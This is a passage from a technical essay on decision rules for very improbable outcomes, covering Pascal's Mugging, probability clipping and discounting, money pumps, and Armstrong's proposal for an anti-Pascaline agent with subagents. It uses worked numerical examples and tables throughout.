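Yudkowsky's mugger made a threat rather than a promise, and a cautious r makes threats more effective. If r(p) = p², a gamble that loses U with probability p and otherwise changes nothing is worth −(1 − (1 − p)²)U, which is about −2pU when p is small. Suppose that paying 5 units removes a 10⁻²⁰ chance of a loss. An expected utility maximiser pays if the loss is greater than 5 × 10²⁰, but the cautious agent pays if it is greater than about 2.5 × 10²⁰. To ignore very improbable losses, an agent needs an r that reaches 1 before p does, which is a second threshold, near p = 1.

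The formula also starts from the worst outcome, u₁, so it doesn't apply to lotteries that have no worst outcome. For these, Wilkinson describes a modified version that values gains upwards from zero and losses downwards from zero, with a separate weighting function for each. He expects supporters of the theory to find this ad hoc, and it makes the result depend on where zero lies.

In Wilkinson's own model of humanity's future, the exact shape of the risk function r determines whether the possible gains have finite value. The chance that the future is worth more than v falls roughly in proportion to 1/√v. Squaring this chance gives 1/v, which still leaves the value of the gains infinite, but cubing it makes the value finite. Wilkinson objects to choosing an attitude to risk in this way, because he thinks it should rest on judgements about simple cases, not on which lotteries the world happens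 to contain.

### Weighting by outcome

Weighted-linear utility, which goes back to the economist Chew Soo Hong, attaches the weight to the outcome itself. If w(u) is the weight of an outcome with utility u, always positive, the value of a lottery is

V(L) = (sum of pᵢw(uᵢ)uᵢ) ÷ (sum of pᵢw(uᵢ)).

*Rational risk‐aversion* (Williamson and Bottomley, 2024) defends weighted-linear utility as a theory of rational choice. Its main argument is that the theory satisfies Betweenness, a weaker condition than Independence. Betweenness requires an agent who is indifferent between two options to be indifferent between either option and a coin toss between them. Buchak's theory violates this. With r(p) = p², an even chance of 10 or nothing is worth the same as 2.5 for certain. But a coin toss between these two options yields 10 with probability 0.25, 2.5 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing, which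 is worth only 1.875. Under weighted-linear utility, the value of a mixture is a weighted average of the values of its parts, so a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either one.

Williamson and Bottomley also want a theory in which risk can matter more when the stakes are higher. With r(p) = p², an even chance of a prize is worth a quarter of the prize, whatever its size. The weight w(U) = 100/(100 + U), with 0 as the worst possible outcome, makes the fraction depend on the size of the prize. An even chance of 1 unit is worth 0.498, almost its expectation of 0.5, while an even chance of 10,000 units is worth about 98, far below its expectation of 5,000.

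What this does to the Mugging depends on how fast the weight falls. If w(0) is 1, a chance p of U is worth

pw(U)U ÷ (pw(U) + 1 − p).

When p is small, this is close to p times w(U)U. If the weight falls at least as fast as 1/U, w(U)U is bounded, and so is the value of the gamble. To apply the weight above to the Mugging, let 0 be the utility of having paid and lost, so that refusing yields 5. Accepting is then never worth more than about 10⁻¹⁸, whatever the mugger promises. If the weight is instead the square root of 100/(100 + U), w(U)U grows without limit, because the weight falls only like 1/√U. The agent then refuses a prize of 10³⁰ but pays once the prize exceeds about 2.5 × 10³⁹.

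The weight also must not fall too fast as U grows. Suppose it is the square of 100/(100 + U). A 1% chance of 100 units is then worth about 0.25, and a 1% chance of 1,000 units about 0.08, so the agent prefers the smaller prize at the same odds.

There is a general test for this kind of mistake. A lottery is worth more than v exactly when the expectation of w(U)(U − v) is positive. The rule therefore never ranks a stochastically dominated lottery higher if, for every v that a lottery can be worth, w(U)(U − v) never falls as U rises. If it does fall for some v, there is a lottery that the agent values less after an improvement. For v close to the worst outcome, 0, the test requires that w(U)U never decrease. To resist the mugger and also respect dominance, an agent thus needs w(U)U to rise towards a ceiling, so the weight must eventually fall in proportion to 1/U. The weight 100/(100 + U) passes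 the test for every v.

It passes for a reason that rather spoils the victory. Let b = U/(100 + U), a quantity that can never reach 1, and let B be its expectation. The weight equals 1 − b, and the weight times the utility equals 100b, so

V(L) = 100B ÷ (1 − B).

This rises whenever B rises. The agent therefore ranks lotteries exactly as an expected utility maximiser with utility b would, so the rule is equivalent to using a bounded utility. Its choices are often sensible. With utility measured in years of life, it stops at the devil's fifth deal, a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years, while an agent that clips at 0.01 goes on to the 4,602nd. But somebody has to choose the number 100 in the weight, which acts as a bound.

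If utility has no lower limit, the test has to hold for arbitrarily large positive and negative values of v. Whenever two outcomes have different weights, some such v makes the better outcome fail. With the weight 1/(1 + |U|), a lottery with a 10% chance of 0 and a 90% chance of −9 has a value of about −4.3. Raising the better outcome from 0 to 1 lowers the value to about −5.4. When utility is unbounded in both directions, expected utility, which gives all outcomes equal weight, is the only weighted-linear rule that never prefers a dominated lottery.

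### The geometric expectation

The geometric expectation raises each utility to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. Its logarithm is the expectation of log utility, so it ranks lotteries as Daniel Bernoulli's theory did, but with utility in place of money. The St Petersburg game has a geometric expectation of 4.

Logarithms grow slowly but have no upper bound. An agent with 100 units that stands to lose 5 in the Mugging will pay if the prize is a number with about 2 × 10¹⁸ digits. A St Petersburg game whose prizes are 2 to the power 2ⁿ has an infinite geometric expectation. The geometric expectation also has no sensible value when some utilities are negative, and it is 0 for any lottery with even a tiny chance of utility 0. An agent that cannot rule out such an outcome for any of its options has no way to choose between them.

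### One scheme for the operators

Clipping, trimming, the quantile rules and Armstrong's mean of n − 1 quantiles are all rank-dependent, with an r that is zero up to a cut-off. Naive discounting has no such r. It uses the formula for weighted-linear utility with weights of 1 or 0, but each outcome's weight depends on its probability. The last column of the table gives the probabilities at which a large enough prize beats any sure payoff, assuming unbounded utility.

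| Operator | What sets the weight | Form of the weight | Fanatical at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted expected utility, r strictly increasing | rank | r(p), for example p² | every p above 0 |
| Clipped expectation | rank, with a cut-off | r is 0 up to ε, then p, then 1 from 1 − ε | p above ε |
| Trimmed expectation | rank, with a cut-off | r is 0 up to ε, then (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε), then 1 from 1 − ε | p above ε |
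| Single quantile Q(τ) | rank, with a cut-off | r is 0 up to 1 − τ, then 1 | p above 1 − τ |
| Mean of n − 1 quantiles | rank, with a cut-off | r is 0 up to 1/n, then rises in equal steps | p above 1/n |
| Naive discounting | cut-off on each outcome's probability | 0 below ε, otherwise 1 | p of at least ε |
| Weighted-linear utility, w(U)U without a ceiling | outcome | for example 1/√(1 + U) | every p above 0 |
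| Weighted-linear utility, w(U)U with a ceiling | outcome | for example 100/(100 + U) | no p below 1 |
| Geometric expectation | outcome | log U replaces U | every p above 0, if all utilities are positive |

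## Inconsistency across several choices

An operator with a cut-off ignores an outcome only while its probability is below the cut-off, and that probability can change as events happen. An agent that follows such an operator may therefore prefer one option before a coin lands and another afterwards. Expected utility maximisers avoid this, at least when there are finitely many outcomes, because their preferences satisfy Independence.

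### A preference that a coin reverses

Let ε be 0.01, and suppose an agent that clips can choose between a 0.015 chance of 1,000 units and 1 unit for certain. The gamble is worth 0.015 × 1,000 = 15, so the agent chooses it. Now suppose a fair coin is flipped first. On heads the agent gets the option it picked, and on tails it gets nothing. The gamble's chance of success falls to 0.0075, which is below ε, so its clipped value is 0. The sure unit becomes a 0.5 chance of 1 unit, worth 0.5, so the agent now prefers it. This violates Independence, which requires the same preference with or without the coin because tails gives nothing either way.

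An agent that trims also switches, because its values for the two options change from about 5.1 and 1 to 0 and 0.5. A median maximiser switches at higher probabilities. It prefers a 0.6 chance of 1,000 units to 1 unit for certain, but not if it has only a 0.8 chance of receiving what it chose, because its chance of 1,000 units then falls to 0.48, which is below one half. Squaring probabilities leads to the Allais preferences, which also violate Independence. The geometric expectation and the weight 100/(100 + U) satisfy Independence, because both amount to maximising the expectation of some other utility function.

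If the agent can wait for the coin before choosing, the reversal makes it abandon its plan. Before the toss, it plans to take the sure unit on heads, because that plan scores 0.5 and the alternative scores 0. Once the coin lands heads, the gamble scores 15 and the sure unit scores 1, so it takes the gamble. An agent that foresees this will pay to prevent it. Suppose that, before the toss, someone offers to withdraw the gamble for 0.1 units. If the agent pays, it gets 0.9 on heads and −0.1 on tails, which scores 0.4. If it doesn't pay, it will take the gamble on heads, which scores 0 before the toss. So it pays, although it could have had 1 on heads and 0 on tails for free by keeping to its plan. It would also pay to choose before seeing the coin. Kosonen notes that agents who violate Independence generally avoid free information.

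### Kosonen's money pump

Kosonen applies a money pump designed by Johan Gustafsson to probability discounting. It uses three options, with a dollar counting as one unit of utility. Option A gives nothing for certain, B gives an even chance of gaining $1 or losing $1,000,000, and C gives $1 for certain. An event e has a probability of 0.02, and ε is again 0.01.

| Lottery | Overall chances | Clipped | Trimmed |
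|---|---|---|---|
| A if e happens, otherwise C | $0: 0.02; $1: 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| B if e happens, otherwise C | −$1,000,000: 0.01; $1: 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| The B lottery less half a cent | as above, each $0.005 lower | 0.995 | 0.995 |

The agent starts with the B lottery. An exploiter offers to exchange it for the same lottery less half a cent. If the agent declines and e then happens, the exploiter offers to exchange B for A. The argument runs as follows:

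1. The agent prefers A to B, so it would accept the later exchange.
2. It can predict this by backward induction, which means working out its last choice first and reasoning back from there.
3. Declining the early exchange therefore leaves it, in effect, with the A lottery.
4. It prefers the B lottery less half a cent to the A lottery, so it accepts the early exchange.
5. If it had declined both exchanges, it would have been half a cent richer whether or not e happened.
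6. A rational agent does not follow its own preferences to a result that is worse in every state than one it could have had.

The agent has also paid to lose an option, since it can no longer exchange B for A. The size of the loss in B makes no difference to its choice, and the choice stays the same even if B is almost certain to end badly. Suppose e has a probability of 0.0101 and B loses the million dollars 99% of the time. The overall chance of the loss is still just below 0.01, so the agent still prefers the B lottery.

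Kosonen proves the result for stochastic discounting, her version of clipping, and for tail discounting. She thinks every form of probability discounting faces the same difficulty, because mixing a gamble with something else can push any probability below the threshold. She also criticizes the proposal to ignore whatever one knows will not happen. Suppose you know that a lottery ticket needing seven correct numbers will lose, but you don't know that a ticket needing five will lose. You hold the five-number ticket, and if you get five numbers right, someone will offer to exchange it for the seven-number ticket. By then you will no longer know that the seven-number ticket will lose, so you will want to swap. Today you consider that ticket worthless, so you would pay to cancel the offer.

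Both of her operators also violate Continuity, in the form that requires some mixture of the best and worst lotteries to be better than the middle one and some other mixture to be worse. Pruss's version of clipping violates it because its values jump. With ε at 0.01, a 0.01 chance of 1,000 units is worth 0, while any higher chance is worth more than 10. Suppose the worst lottery is that 0.01 chance, the middle one is 5 units for certain, and the best is 1,000 units for certain. Mixing any of the best lottery into the worst raises the value above 10, so no mixture is worse than the sure 5.

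Breaking ties by expected utility violates Continuity, even though trimmed values don't jump. Suppose the worst lottery gives an even chance of 1 or 0. The middle lottery is the same, except that 0.001 of the chance of winning pays 1,000 instead of 1. The two have the same trimmed value, so the tie-break favours the middle one. But mixing any chance of a sure 1 into the worst lottery raises its trimmed value above the one they shared. Kosonen nevertheless treats the money pump for Independence as the harder challenge.

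### Ways out of the pump

An agent that stopped looking ahead and judged each offer by itself would decline the half-cent exchange, since the lottery it already has is plainly better. But an exploiter could start it with the A lottery instead. The agent would pay a small fee to switch to the B lottery and, if e happened, pay again to exchange B for A. It would then be back where it started, having paid two fees.

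Kosonen also considers versions of discounting that measure gains and losses from what the agent already has. If the agent already has the B lottery, switching to the A lottery gives it a 0.01 chance of being a million dollars better off and a 0.01 chance of being a dollar worse off. If it ignores both chances, the lotteries tie, and the tie-break favours A. This removes the violation, but only because the agent owned the B lottery at the start. If the agent starts with nothing and the exploiter offers it the lottery, it still pays the half cent.

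Resolute choice, Kosonen's main candidate, means adopting a plan and carrying it out unless something unexpected happens. A resolute agent plans to decline both exchanges and loses nothing to the exploiter. But if e happens, it has to keep B, and so accept an even chance of losing a million dollars for the sake of one dollar, when it could leave without losing anything. Kosonen says no reasonable view recommends this. A defender can answer that resolute agents are supposed to do things they would reject as isolated choices. Kosonen replies that this choice goes beyond anything resoluteness could justify.

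Kosonen then considers a case without the exploiter, in which the agent can lock in its later choice for free before it learns whether e has happened. The agent would lock in B, which she also considers irrational. In a footnote, she allows that this may beg the question, since calling it irrational to lock in B may be no different from calling it irrational to prefer the B lottery. Still, the lock-in shows that an agent with this preference accepts a 1% chance of losing a million dollars to get a 1% chance of one more dollar.

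Expected utility maximisers with unbounded utilities are also exposed to money pumps, because they violate versions of Independence for infinitely many outcomes, a 2021 result by Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs that Kosonen cites. For example, a player who has just won 1,024 units in the St Petersburg game would pay to exchange them for a new ticket, which has infinite expected utility.

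### Small risks that add up

A commenter on *Anti-Pascaline agent* imagined a self-driving car that ignores risks below 1 in 10,000. It overtakes into oncoming traffic whenever the chance of a collision is low enough, and after a few years it has a horrific accident. If each manoeuvre carries a risk of just under 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one collision in 10,000 manoeuvres is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63.

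Small risks also add up across people, as in Lundgren and Stefánsson's ten thousand towns. In Kosonen's example, someone fires into the air at a celebration, which briefly excites everyone in the crowd. If each person's negligible risk of being hit counts as zero, the shot is better for everybody, even though the bullet will probably hit someone.

Kosonen lists Isaacs among those who have discussed how discounting small probabilities violates dominance, and the problem is especially clear when choices are repeated. Suppose a lottery has 20,000 tickets, one of which will win. For each ticket, someone offers the agent 1 unit now, on condition that it loses a million units if that ticket wins. Each loss has a probability of 1 in 20,000, which is below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, so an agent that ignores probabilities below the threshold and considers the offers one at a time accepts them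 all. It collects 20,000 units but is certain to lose a million. Refusing every offer would have left it 980,000 units better off whichever ticket won.

The chances of improbable gains accumulate too. If independent muggers each have a probability p of delivering, the chance that at least one delivers passes ε after about ε/p offers. In the Mugging, with p at 10⁻²⁰ and ε at 0.01, that takes about 10¹⁸ offers, compared with about 7 × 10¹⁹ for a median maximiser. If p were one in a million, it would take about 10,000. If instead all the promises depend on the same doubtful claim about magic, the chance that at least one mugger delivers can never exceed the probability of that claim, however many muggers appear.

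### Choosing a whole policy

The main reply to these cases is to apply the operator once, to complete policies, as Armstrong's agent does in what he calls its "ultra-choice". Such an agent would recognise the 63% chance of a collision and drive more carefully. With the 20,000 tickets, and ε at 1 in 10,000, it would accept two of the offers and refuse the rest, since a third would raise the chance of disaster above ε. In effect, the agent has a lifetime allowance of risk that it may ignore, and it will use up the allowance for even a trivial gain.

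Smith allows a different ε for each lottery, which leaves room for a similar reply, because an agent could lower ε for a risk it will face often. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an online essay that responds to a 2025 collection on longtermism, Monton says more directly that people who discount should evaluate repeated decisions together, but doesn't say how.

The essay's own example is seat belts. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that acting on one-in-a-million odds is not fanatical, since people sensibly wear a seat belt on a 500-mile drive, which carries about that risk of death. The essay replies that the risk of driving a single mile is 500 times smaller. A driver who decides mile by mile and ignores risks that small will drive all 500 miles without a belt. The essay therefore recommends judging the policy of wearing a seat belt by the lifetime risk of dying in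 a car crash, which it puts at about 1 in 100.

For a chain of trades, the essay proposes that the agent keep a running total of small changes in probability, so that a long series of them isn't ignored. The agent ignores changes smaller than the threshold until their total reaches it, then counts the whole total. It also refuses any trade that would take its chance of winning below the threshold. The proposal does little for the person bargaining with the devil, who keeps trading for about as long as an agent that clips.

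There is also disagreement about how many decisions belong in one policy. The essay would include other people's decisions, so that a $10 donation counts as part of humanity's whole effort against extinction. One commenter accepts the policy view for seat belts but not for donations. Someone who talks themselves out of wearing a belt today can use the same reasoning tomorrow, so the decision affects their own later risk. A person's donation has no comparable influence on what everyone else gives. On the commenter's view, an agent can consider each decision separately as long as it counts the effect on its own future decisions.

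Kosonen's exploiter also gains nothing from an agent that chooses at the policy level, because the agent's best plan is to decline both exchanges. Her objection to resolute choice then fully applies, since the agent has to keep B if e happens. The best plan also depends on how many rounds of the pump the agent expects. If it expects two independent rounds, the plan to keep B has a 2% chance of at least one loss, which is above ε. The agent then takes the million dollars into account and plans to take A.

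Could Armstrong's agent do without resoluteness? A commenter accused him of building an agent with intransitive preferences. He answered that once the agent has made its ultra-choice, it is an ordinary expected utility maximiser, with its utilities clipped at the limits that its policy sets. The limits do fix a transitive ranking, but the agent may not rank its own policy first. Let ε be 0.01, and compare two policies:

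| Policy | Outcomes | Value with its own limits | Value with the first policy's limits, 0 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 or 10, each with probability 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 4.97 with probability 0.991; 10 with probability 0.009 | 4.97 | about 5.02 |

The agent adopts the first policy. If it then maximises expected utility within that policy's limits, it prefers the second, because the small chance of 10 now counts. Even if a policy yields 10 for certain, the agent has no reason to carry it out, because both of its limits are 10 and every outcome therefore counts as 10. The agent stays consistent only if it sticks to the policy it adopted, whatever it would prefer later.

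### Seven worlds with coupons

A real agent cannot evaluate every possible policy, so Armstrong has it delegate to short-sighted subagents. The agent still judges the whole policy, but it can only choose the subagents' ε. The right value depends on the world, so it is not always lower than the agent's own, and the agent does not necessarily drift towards plain expected utility.

His proof uses coupons that pay 1 unit with a stated probability and otherwise nothing. Each costs ε² units, just enough to break ties. In the table, the agent's own ε is 0.01, so a coupon costs 0.0001 units. In worlds 4 to 7, a fair coin flip determines what the subagent can buy.

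| World | What the subagent can buy | Chance of any payout if it buys everything | Agent's best plan | Subagent's ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a 0.75% coupon | 0.75% | buy nothing | same |
| 2 | a 1.5% coupon | 1.5% | buy | same |
| 3 | a 0.75% coupon, twice | about 1.5% | buy both | lower, below 0.0075 |
| 4 | heads: a 1.5% coupon; tails: nothing | 0.75% | buy nothing | higher, above 0.015 |
| 5 | heads: a 1.5% coupon; tails: a 1.5% coupon that pays 2 | 1.5% | buy whichever is on offer | same |
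| 6 | heads: a 0.75% coupon; tails: a 1.5% coupon that pays 2 | 1.125% | buy whichever is on offer | lower, below 0.0075 |
| 7 | heads: a 0.75% coupon; tails: a 1.05% coupon that pays 2 | 0.9% | buy nothing | higher, above 0.0105 |

Armstrong writes in his summary of the results that the agent must lower ε in world 2, but he means world 3. In that world, a subagent with an ε of 0.01 would refuse both coupons, because it considers them one at a time and each has only a 0.75% chance of paying out. The agent sees that together they pay out with a probability above ε, so it needs a subagent with an ε low enough to count a chance of 0.75%.

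World 4 repeats the coin toss that began this section. The subagent acts only after heads, when the coupon has a 1.5% chance of paying, so it would buy. The agent evaluates the purchase before the toss, when the chance is 0.75%, and wants the subagent to refuse. In world 5, the total chance of winning something is 1.5%, but the chance of winning 2 is only 0.75%. The agent therefore values the double prize as if it paid 1, and still buys. Worlds 6 and 7 differ only in the odds of the double coupon. Lowering them from 1.5% to 1.05% reduces the total chance from just above ε to just below it, and reverses what the agent wants its subagent to do.

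So an agent lowers ε for subagents that will have many chances to win and raises it for subagents that may never get one. It has to know which kind of world it is in before it can set ε.

### Irrelevant information

Armstrong also proves a more reassuring result for successors that choose complete policies, as the agent does. Suppose X is a fact that doesn't affect utility, such as the result of a coin toss nobody has bet on. If the agent has to design successors that will learn X before they act, it will give them its own decision rule and ε, perhaps with a different way of breaking ties.

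The agent's best policy might depend on the toss X, with one action for heads and another for tails. But the agent can toss a private coin with the same odds and follow that instead. This leaves the probability of every utility level unchanged, so the new policy is just as good, and it prescribes the same behaviour whatever X turns out to be. A successor that has seen X therefore has no reason to depart from it.

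A case in which the agent actually wants to toss a coin poses some difficulty for the theorem. Suppose the safe option yields 9 units for certain, while the risky one yields 10 with probability 0.98 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.02. When ε is 0.01, the risky option's clipped value is −10.2. If a fair coin decides between the two, the chance of the loss falls to 0.01, so the agent ignores it and values the toss at 9.49, more than either option alone. An expected utility maximiser would never value a toss above the better of the two options.

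Suppose the public coin has already landed heads. A successor that sees this tosses its own coin, as expected from the theorem, and expects 9.49. But if its coin also lands heads, its plan requires the risky option, which it now values at −10.2. If it reconsiders, it will prefer to toss again and will keep tossing until the coin lands tails and it can take the safe option, so it never gets the 9.49 it planned for. By the theorem, the successor has a policy as good as the original, but it still has to carry out that policy after seeing its own coin.

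The condition that X is irrelevant also excludes most of what an agent learns. In world 4, the coin determines whether the subagent can buy a coupon, so it is relevant to utility. If a copy of the agent learned that the coin landed heads and then made a new choice, it would buy the coupon, which the original agent wanted it to refuse.

### The insurance company

A commenter suggested that Armstrong's agent could effectively return to an ε of zero by creating a subagent that acts as an insurance company. This subagent would buy every improbable prospect from the other subagents at roughly its expected value. The others would then consider a certain payment instead of a tiny chance, so they would stop ignoring such prospects.

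Whether the agent wants this company depends on what the company would hold. Payments among the agent's own subagents cancel out, so the agent judges only the pooled prospects, as part of its policy. A pool of two 0.75% coupons is world 3, where the agent wants both. A pool whose total chance of paying anything is below ε is worth nothing to it. If the pool contains thousands of ordinary coupons and one mugger's promise, the agent counts the coupons but values the promise at no more than the utility at its upper cut. It would not let the company pay the promise's full expected value of 10¹⁰ units. The company therefore helps short-sighted subagents carry out the policy that the agent already wanted. A payment from an outside buyer, by contrast, would be a real gain that the agent could count.

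The same commenter claimed that an agent would always gain by handing everything to a successor with half its ε. Someone replied that the successor, for higher utility, would take risks that the original would refuse. In World 1, for example, a successor with an ε of 0.005 would buy the 0.75% coupon.

In April 2015 Armstrong followed the proposal with a post titled *Anti-Pascaline satisficer*. A satisficer is an agent that aims for a good enough result instead of the best one, and the lower cut can help it stop. Suppose that utility stops rising at some target and the agent is 99.5% sure it has reached it. An expected utility maximiser can still gain by checking again, and then by checking its checks. An agent that clips at 0.01 ignores the remaining 0.5% chance that it has not reached the target, so it already scores the full target and has no need to check.

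### Planning for muggers

Planning ahead does not protect an agent that keeps the ordinary expectation. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers is preying on expected utility maximisers, and Pascal decides to plan his response to the next one. If he expects to judge the evidence correctly, his best plan is to accept every offer that will look good at the time, which is what he would do without a plan.

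Arnauld then asks what happens if Pascal misjudges the probability. Suppose that half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and that Pascal cannot tell them apart and guesses at random. Whatever he guesses, the average chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. His wallet is worth 1 unit, and each mugger offers a payoff that makes the deal worth 1.5 units by Pascal's own estimate. If he guesses the higher probability, the offer is worth about 0.75 units based on the average chance, and he should plan to refuse. If he guesses the lower one, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and the offer is worth about 7,500 units. Pascal should therefore plan to pay only the muggers he judges less likely to be honest.

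Pascal objects that if his guesses carry no information, he should ignore them and keep to the average. Arnauld agrees, but points out that real guesses carry some information and that Pascal may misjudge how much. In a richer model, the true probability centres on 10⁻¹⁶ with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and Pascal's error has a standard deviation of three. Russell calculates that Pascal should plan to divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225 and to multiply an estimate of 10⁻²⁰ by about 1,500. On the first estimate, he would then refuse a hundredfold return but accept a thousandfold one.

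These figures seem to be wrong. Calculated directly from the two distributions, the expected probability given an estimate of 10⁻¹² is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹², so Pascal should raise the estimate slightly instead of cutting it. An improbable extreme dominates even this correction for error, because about half of the expectation comes from cases in which the true probability is above roughly 4 × 10⁻⁹, and such cases have less than one chance in 10,000.

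Pascal is easier to exploit under the corrected figures, and they support Russell's broader conclusion. The correction is always finite, so a large enough promise overcomes it. An agent that clips whole policies does better in the two-mugger model. Neither kind of mugger has more than a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, so the agent plans to refuse every mugger unless it expects an astronomical number of independent offers.

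### Cibinel's dilemma

An agent that chooses between policies merges many small possibilities into a few larger ones, and the result depends on how it merges them. Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) starts from lotteries in which every outcome is improbable, such as Pruss's random integer. Someone who discounts small probabilities needs a procedure for separating these harmless cases from muggings. Cibinel argues that any such procedure either gives verdicts as fanatical as those of expected utility or leads to cyclic preferences.

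*Some thoughts on fanaticism* runs into the first problem while trying to repair naive discounting. It first averages improbable payoffs together until their combined probability reaches the threshold, here one in a million. Suppose a gamble pays ten million units with a probability of 1 in 1.5 million, and a single unit with the same probability. Each payoff alone falls below the threshold, but together they have a probability of about 1.3 in a million and an average of about five million, which makes the gamble worth more than 6 units. The agent gives up a sure unit for the gamble, even though it is attractive only because of a payoff the agent had resolved to ignore.

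The essay proposes averaging only payoffs of similar size, for example within a factor of ten. That excludes the ten million but adds another arbitrary number. It also fails for a lottery with two million equally likely payoffs, each a hundred times the one before, because the agent can't merge any of them and so ignores them all. The essay acknowledges this failure and says that probably no decision theory can handle that lottery well.

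Pairwise state discounting illustrates the other side of the dilemma, since it led to a cycle among three lotteries. Tail discounting, which Cibinel also considers, cannot produce a cycle, because it ranks lotteries by one number and breaks ties by a second. If the dilemma is sound, tail discounting must therefore be fanatical in some cases. Tarsney (2023) argues from general principles in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that nobody can reject fanaticism in every case while keeping preferences free of cycles and respecting a minimal form of dominance. Tail discounting meets both conditions, so by his argument it cannot resist fanaticism in every case.

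The fanatical cases arise when an agent already has a fair chance of an enormous gain. Suppose an agent with ε = 0.01 has a 2% chance of gaining 10³⁰ units from some other source, and a mugger offers to raise that chance by 10⁻²⁰ for 5 units. An agent that clips will count this increase in full, as it would a small reduction in the risk of extinction, so it values the increase at 10¹⁰ units and accepts the offer.

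## Background uncertainty and the arguments for fanaticism

An agent that already has a 2% chance of the mugger's own prize will pay to raise that chance slightly. It will also pay if the 2% chance is of something unrelated. Suppose an agent that clips with ε = 0.01 has a 2% chance of gaining 10⁴⁰ units from a source unconnected with the mugger, who makes the standard offer of a 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10³⁰ units for 5. The last 0.02 of the agent's line now has a height of about 10⁴⁰. The upper cut at 0.99 falls within that stretch, so the clipping point rises from −5 to about 10⁴⁰ and the mugger's prize counts in full. Accepting adds

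0.98 × 10⁻²⁰ × 10³⁰ − 5 ≈ 9.8 × 10⁹

units to the clipped value, where 0.98 is the chance that the agent doesn't win the larger prize anyway. The agent pays, and so does one that trims. If the unrelated chance were 0.5% instead of 2%, the clipping point would stay at −5 and both agents would refuse.

The unrelated prize can be smaller than the mugger's. At a 2% chance, any prize above about 5 × 10²⁰ units is enough, even though the agent then values the mugger's prize at no more than the unrelated one. An unrelated 2% chance of an enormous loss lowers the other clipping point and makes the agent give in to threats. Choosing a whole policy does not prevent this, because anything that makes the policy's total utility uncertain can move the clipping points.

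### Final value or changes

The agent could instead pick a baseline, such as what will happen if it refuses, and apply the operator to each option's differences from that baseline. The mugger's offer then consists of a near-certain loss of 5 and a 10⁻²⁰ chance of a gain, so it scores −5 whatever else the agent might win.

A small case of Kosonen's shows what depends on this decision. The threshold is 0.02, and the agent faces a 0.01 chance of losing $1,000. Stochastic discounting, her rule that works outwards from zero, treats the risk differently depending on what counts as zero:

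| Rule | Agent has nothing | Agent has $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic discounting of final value | loss ignored, value $0 | loss counts, value $1,990 |
| Stochastic discounting of changes | loss ignored, change $0 | loss ignored, change $0 |
| Clipping final value at both ends | loss ignored, value $0 | loss ignored, value $2,000 |

If the agent has $2,000, it is certain to keep at least $1,000 and has a 0.99 chance of keeping the rest, so the first rule gives 1,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $1,990. Clipping at both ends raises the worst 0.02 of the probability distribution to $2,000, which removes the loss. Only uncertainty about how much the agent has can change which risks two-sided clipping ignores. If a fair coin will decide whether the agent has $2,000 or nothing, the risk lowers the clipped value from $1,000 to $995. This $5 drop is half the risk's expected loss of $10.

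A worse defect of clipping changes, rather than final values, is that it can lead an agent to accept a stochastically dominated lottery. Suppose there are 200 equally likely states, numbered 1 to 200, and the agent's present lottery pays as many units as the number of the state. Someone offers to replace it with a lottery that pays half a unit more in every state except the last, where it pays only half a unit. The change is a gain of 0.5 with probability 0.995 and a loss of 199.5 with probability 0.005. With ε at 0.01, the agent ignores the loss and accepts. But the new lottery's equally likely payoffs are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 199.5, while the old one's were 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 200. The new lottery therefore has the same distribution as the old one less half a unit, and an agent that clips final values would decline it.

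### The step-by-step paradox

Each of these rules gives up something attractive, and several philosophers have argued that every alternative to fanaticism must. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of the value of uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. Reckless theories are the fanatical ones. Timid theories permit an agent to pass up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. The argument rests on two premises, which Kosonen sets out with the devil's chain of offers:

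1. **Anti-Timidity.** A large enough increase in a good payoff makes up for a small enough decrease in its probability.
2. **Transitivity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

The first premise implies that each of the devil's deals is better than the one before. Together with the second premise, this implies that a minute chance of an enormous number of years is better than one year for certain.

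An agent that clips or trims with ε = 0.01 accepts the 4,602nd deal but rejects the next, however many extra years it offers, and so rejects the first premise there. A median maximiser rejects the premise at the 693rd deal, where the chance first falls below one half. The chain breaks at the same deal if the agent instead clips changes relative to the one year that the person already has. An agent that squares probabilities accepts every deal and is therefore reckless.

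An agent that gives up Anti-Timidity at even one step refuses any compensation at that step, however large. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post written after reading Beckstead and Thomas, rejects the pressure to choose among the three kinds of theory. It treats decision theory as a tool that fails when values are huge and that people may set aside without being irrational. On this view, a person could stop trading with the devil at some point without a principle for choosing that point. This doesn't help anyone who has to write down a rule in advance, as Armstrong did for his agent.

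### Lives on a distant planet

Another argument for fanaticism starts from the idea that distant events the agent cannot affect should not change what it ought to do. Simple Separability makes this precise for lotteries with finitely many outcomes. If one lottery is better than another, it remains better when both are combined with the same lottery over what happens in some distant place. Kosonen, following Jeffrey Sanford Russell, shows two ways to derive fanaticism from this principle.

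The first derivation adds the premise More is Better, that a much higher probability of many more happy lives is better than a lower probability of fewer. In the table, an agent chooses between two options, More and Less. A distant planet will have 1,000 happy lives in state 1 and none otherwise. The clipped values again use ε = 0.01.

| | State 1 (0.0095) | State 2 (0.001) | State 3 (0.9895) | Clipped value |
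|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Less | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| More, with the planet | 1,001,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Less, with the planet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 10.5 |

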